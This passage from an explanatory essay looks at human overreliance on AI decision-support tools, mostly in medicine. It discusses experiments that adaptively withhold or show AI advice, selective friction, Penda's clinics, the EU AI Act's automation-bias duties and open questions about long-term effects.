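A hospital couldn't give clinicians wrong AI advice about real patients to find out who overrelies on it. It could test them on old cases with known outcomes, although they might be more careful if they recognised the test. Swaroop and colleagues also expect a person's tendency to overrely to vary with the task and even the day, so one test might not be valid for long.

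In their 2026 experiments, Buçinca and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide when to give each kind of support. In this method, a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. The offline version learns from existing records, so the program does not have to try risky choices on people making real decisions.

They began by recording 142 people as they chose between two sets of exercises for a fictional person with particular goals and health problems. The software gave them one of four kinds of support:

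- no AI help
- an explanation without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation

The program sorted the decisions into 64 situations by the topic of the question, whether the AI was right, the person's need for cognition and how much the person seemed to know. To improve accuracy, it looked for the kind of support that had most often led to right answers in each situation.

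Two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, tested what the program had learned. People it supported were more accurate than people who saw a recommendation and explanation every time. Some groups were also more accurate than the AI. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people working alone. In the second, people low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI.

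The researchers gave the program data on when the AI was wrong, and much of its success came from withholding the AI's advice in those cases. This advantage was unrealistic, because software that could detect its own wrong advice could simply correct it. Swaroop and colleagues made a similar assumption, since their AI was uncertain whenever its advice was completely wrong. Both sets of experiments therefore show what selective support can do when the software can detect its own errors. A real system would have to rely on imperfect signs of error, so its benefit would be smaller.

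The second 2026 experiment also gives some reason to doubt that overreliance comes from too little thought. People low in need for cognition learned more when they saw only explanations than when they also saw recommendations, yet they overrelied more. They may have thought about the misleading explanations and found them convincing. The explanations also praised one option, so people may have taken them as recommendations.

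*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Modiste, a tool that learns which kind of support suits each person as they use it. Srinivasan and Thomason object that Modiste assumes people's responses to each kind of support will stay the same, when their experience with the AI may change how much they trust it.

Selective friction could also make people less careful when nothing interrupts them. In the time-pressure experiment, participants without a deadline overrelied more on immediate advice when they received it only sometimes than when they always received it. A clinician used to being stopped in doubtful cases might likewise assume that advice is safe whenever the software lets her continue. At Penda, about a fifth of the visits given a green tick still contained a diagnostic error.

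### Legal duties on automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to disregard or override a system's output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on that output too much. The article does not require a pause, a question or any other particular safeguard.

Awareness alone may not help much, since wrong advice still lowered the performance of the medical students who had been warned about faulty alerts and of the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI. According to Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), Buçinca has a similar concern about rules that assume a human decision-maker will catch an algorithm's errors. She argues that human oversight could fail unless designers plan how the person and the AI will interact.

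As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2027 to AI in medical devices that need independent assessment before sale. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this until August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, makers of these devices do not yet have to comply.

### What happens after the first session

Most experiments on friction lasted a single session. The food-substitution experiment took 15 minutes on average, and participants in the alien-doctor experiment worked for 20. Penda's study and the Philadelphia trial ran for months in real clinics, but neither measured whether clinicians became more or less likely to accept wrong AI advice.

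A pause could become more or less useful as clinicians get used to it. They might learn to think about something else until it ends, or learn what to check and do it faster. Penda's clinicians resolved more red alerts as the study went on, but they also had coaching.

Early experience with a system may have a lasting influence on how people use it. Swaroop and colleagues compared how people who did not tend to overrely used the AI late in each experiment. In the first, they received a random mix of support for ten minutes before the software adapted to them, and they later followed completely wrong advice 22% of the time. In the second, the software adapted after about six minutes, and those with the personalised version followed such advice 41% of the time. The researchers think the longer period of mixed support taught people to check the AI's answers, but they noticed this pattern only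 after the experiments, so it needs a proper test.

A hospital could test whether a few weeks of compulsory checking has a lasting effect on overreliance. It could introduce the same software with and without the checking, then give clinicians old cases with planted errors every month.
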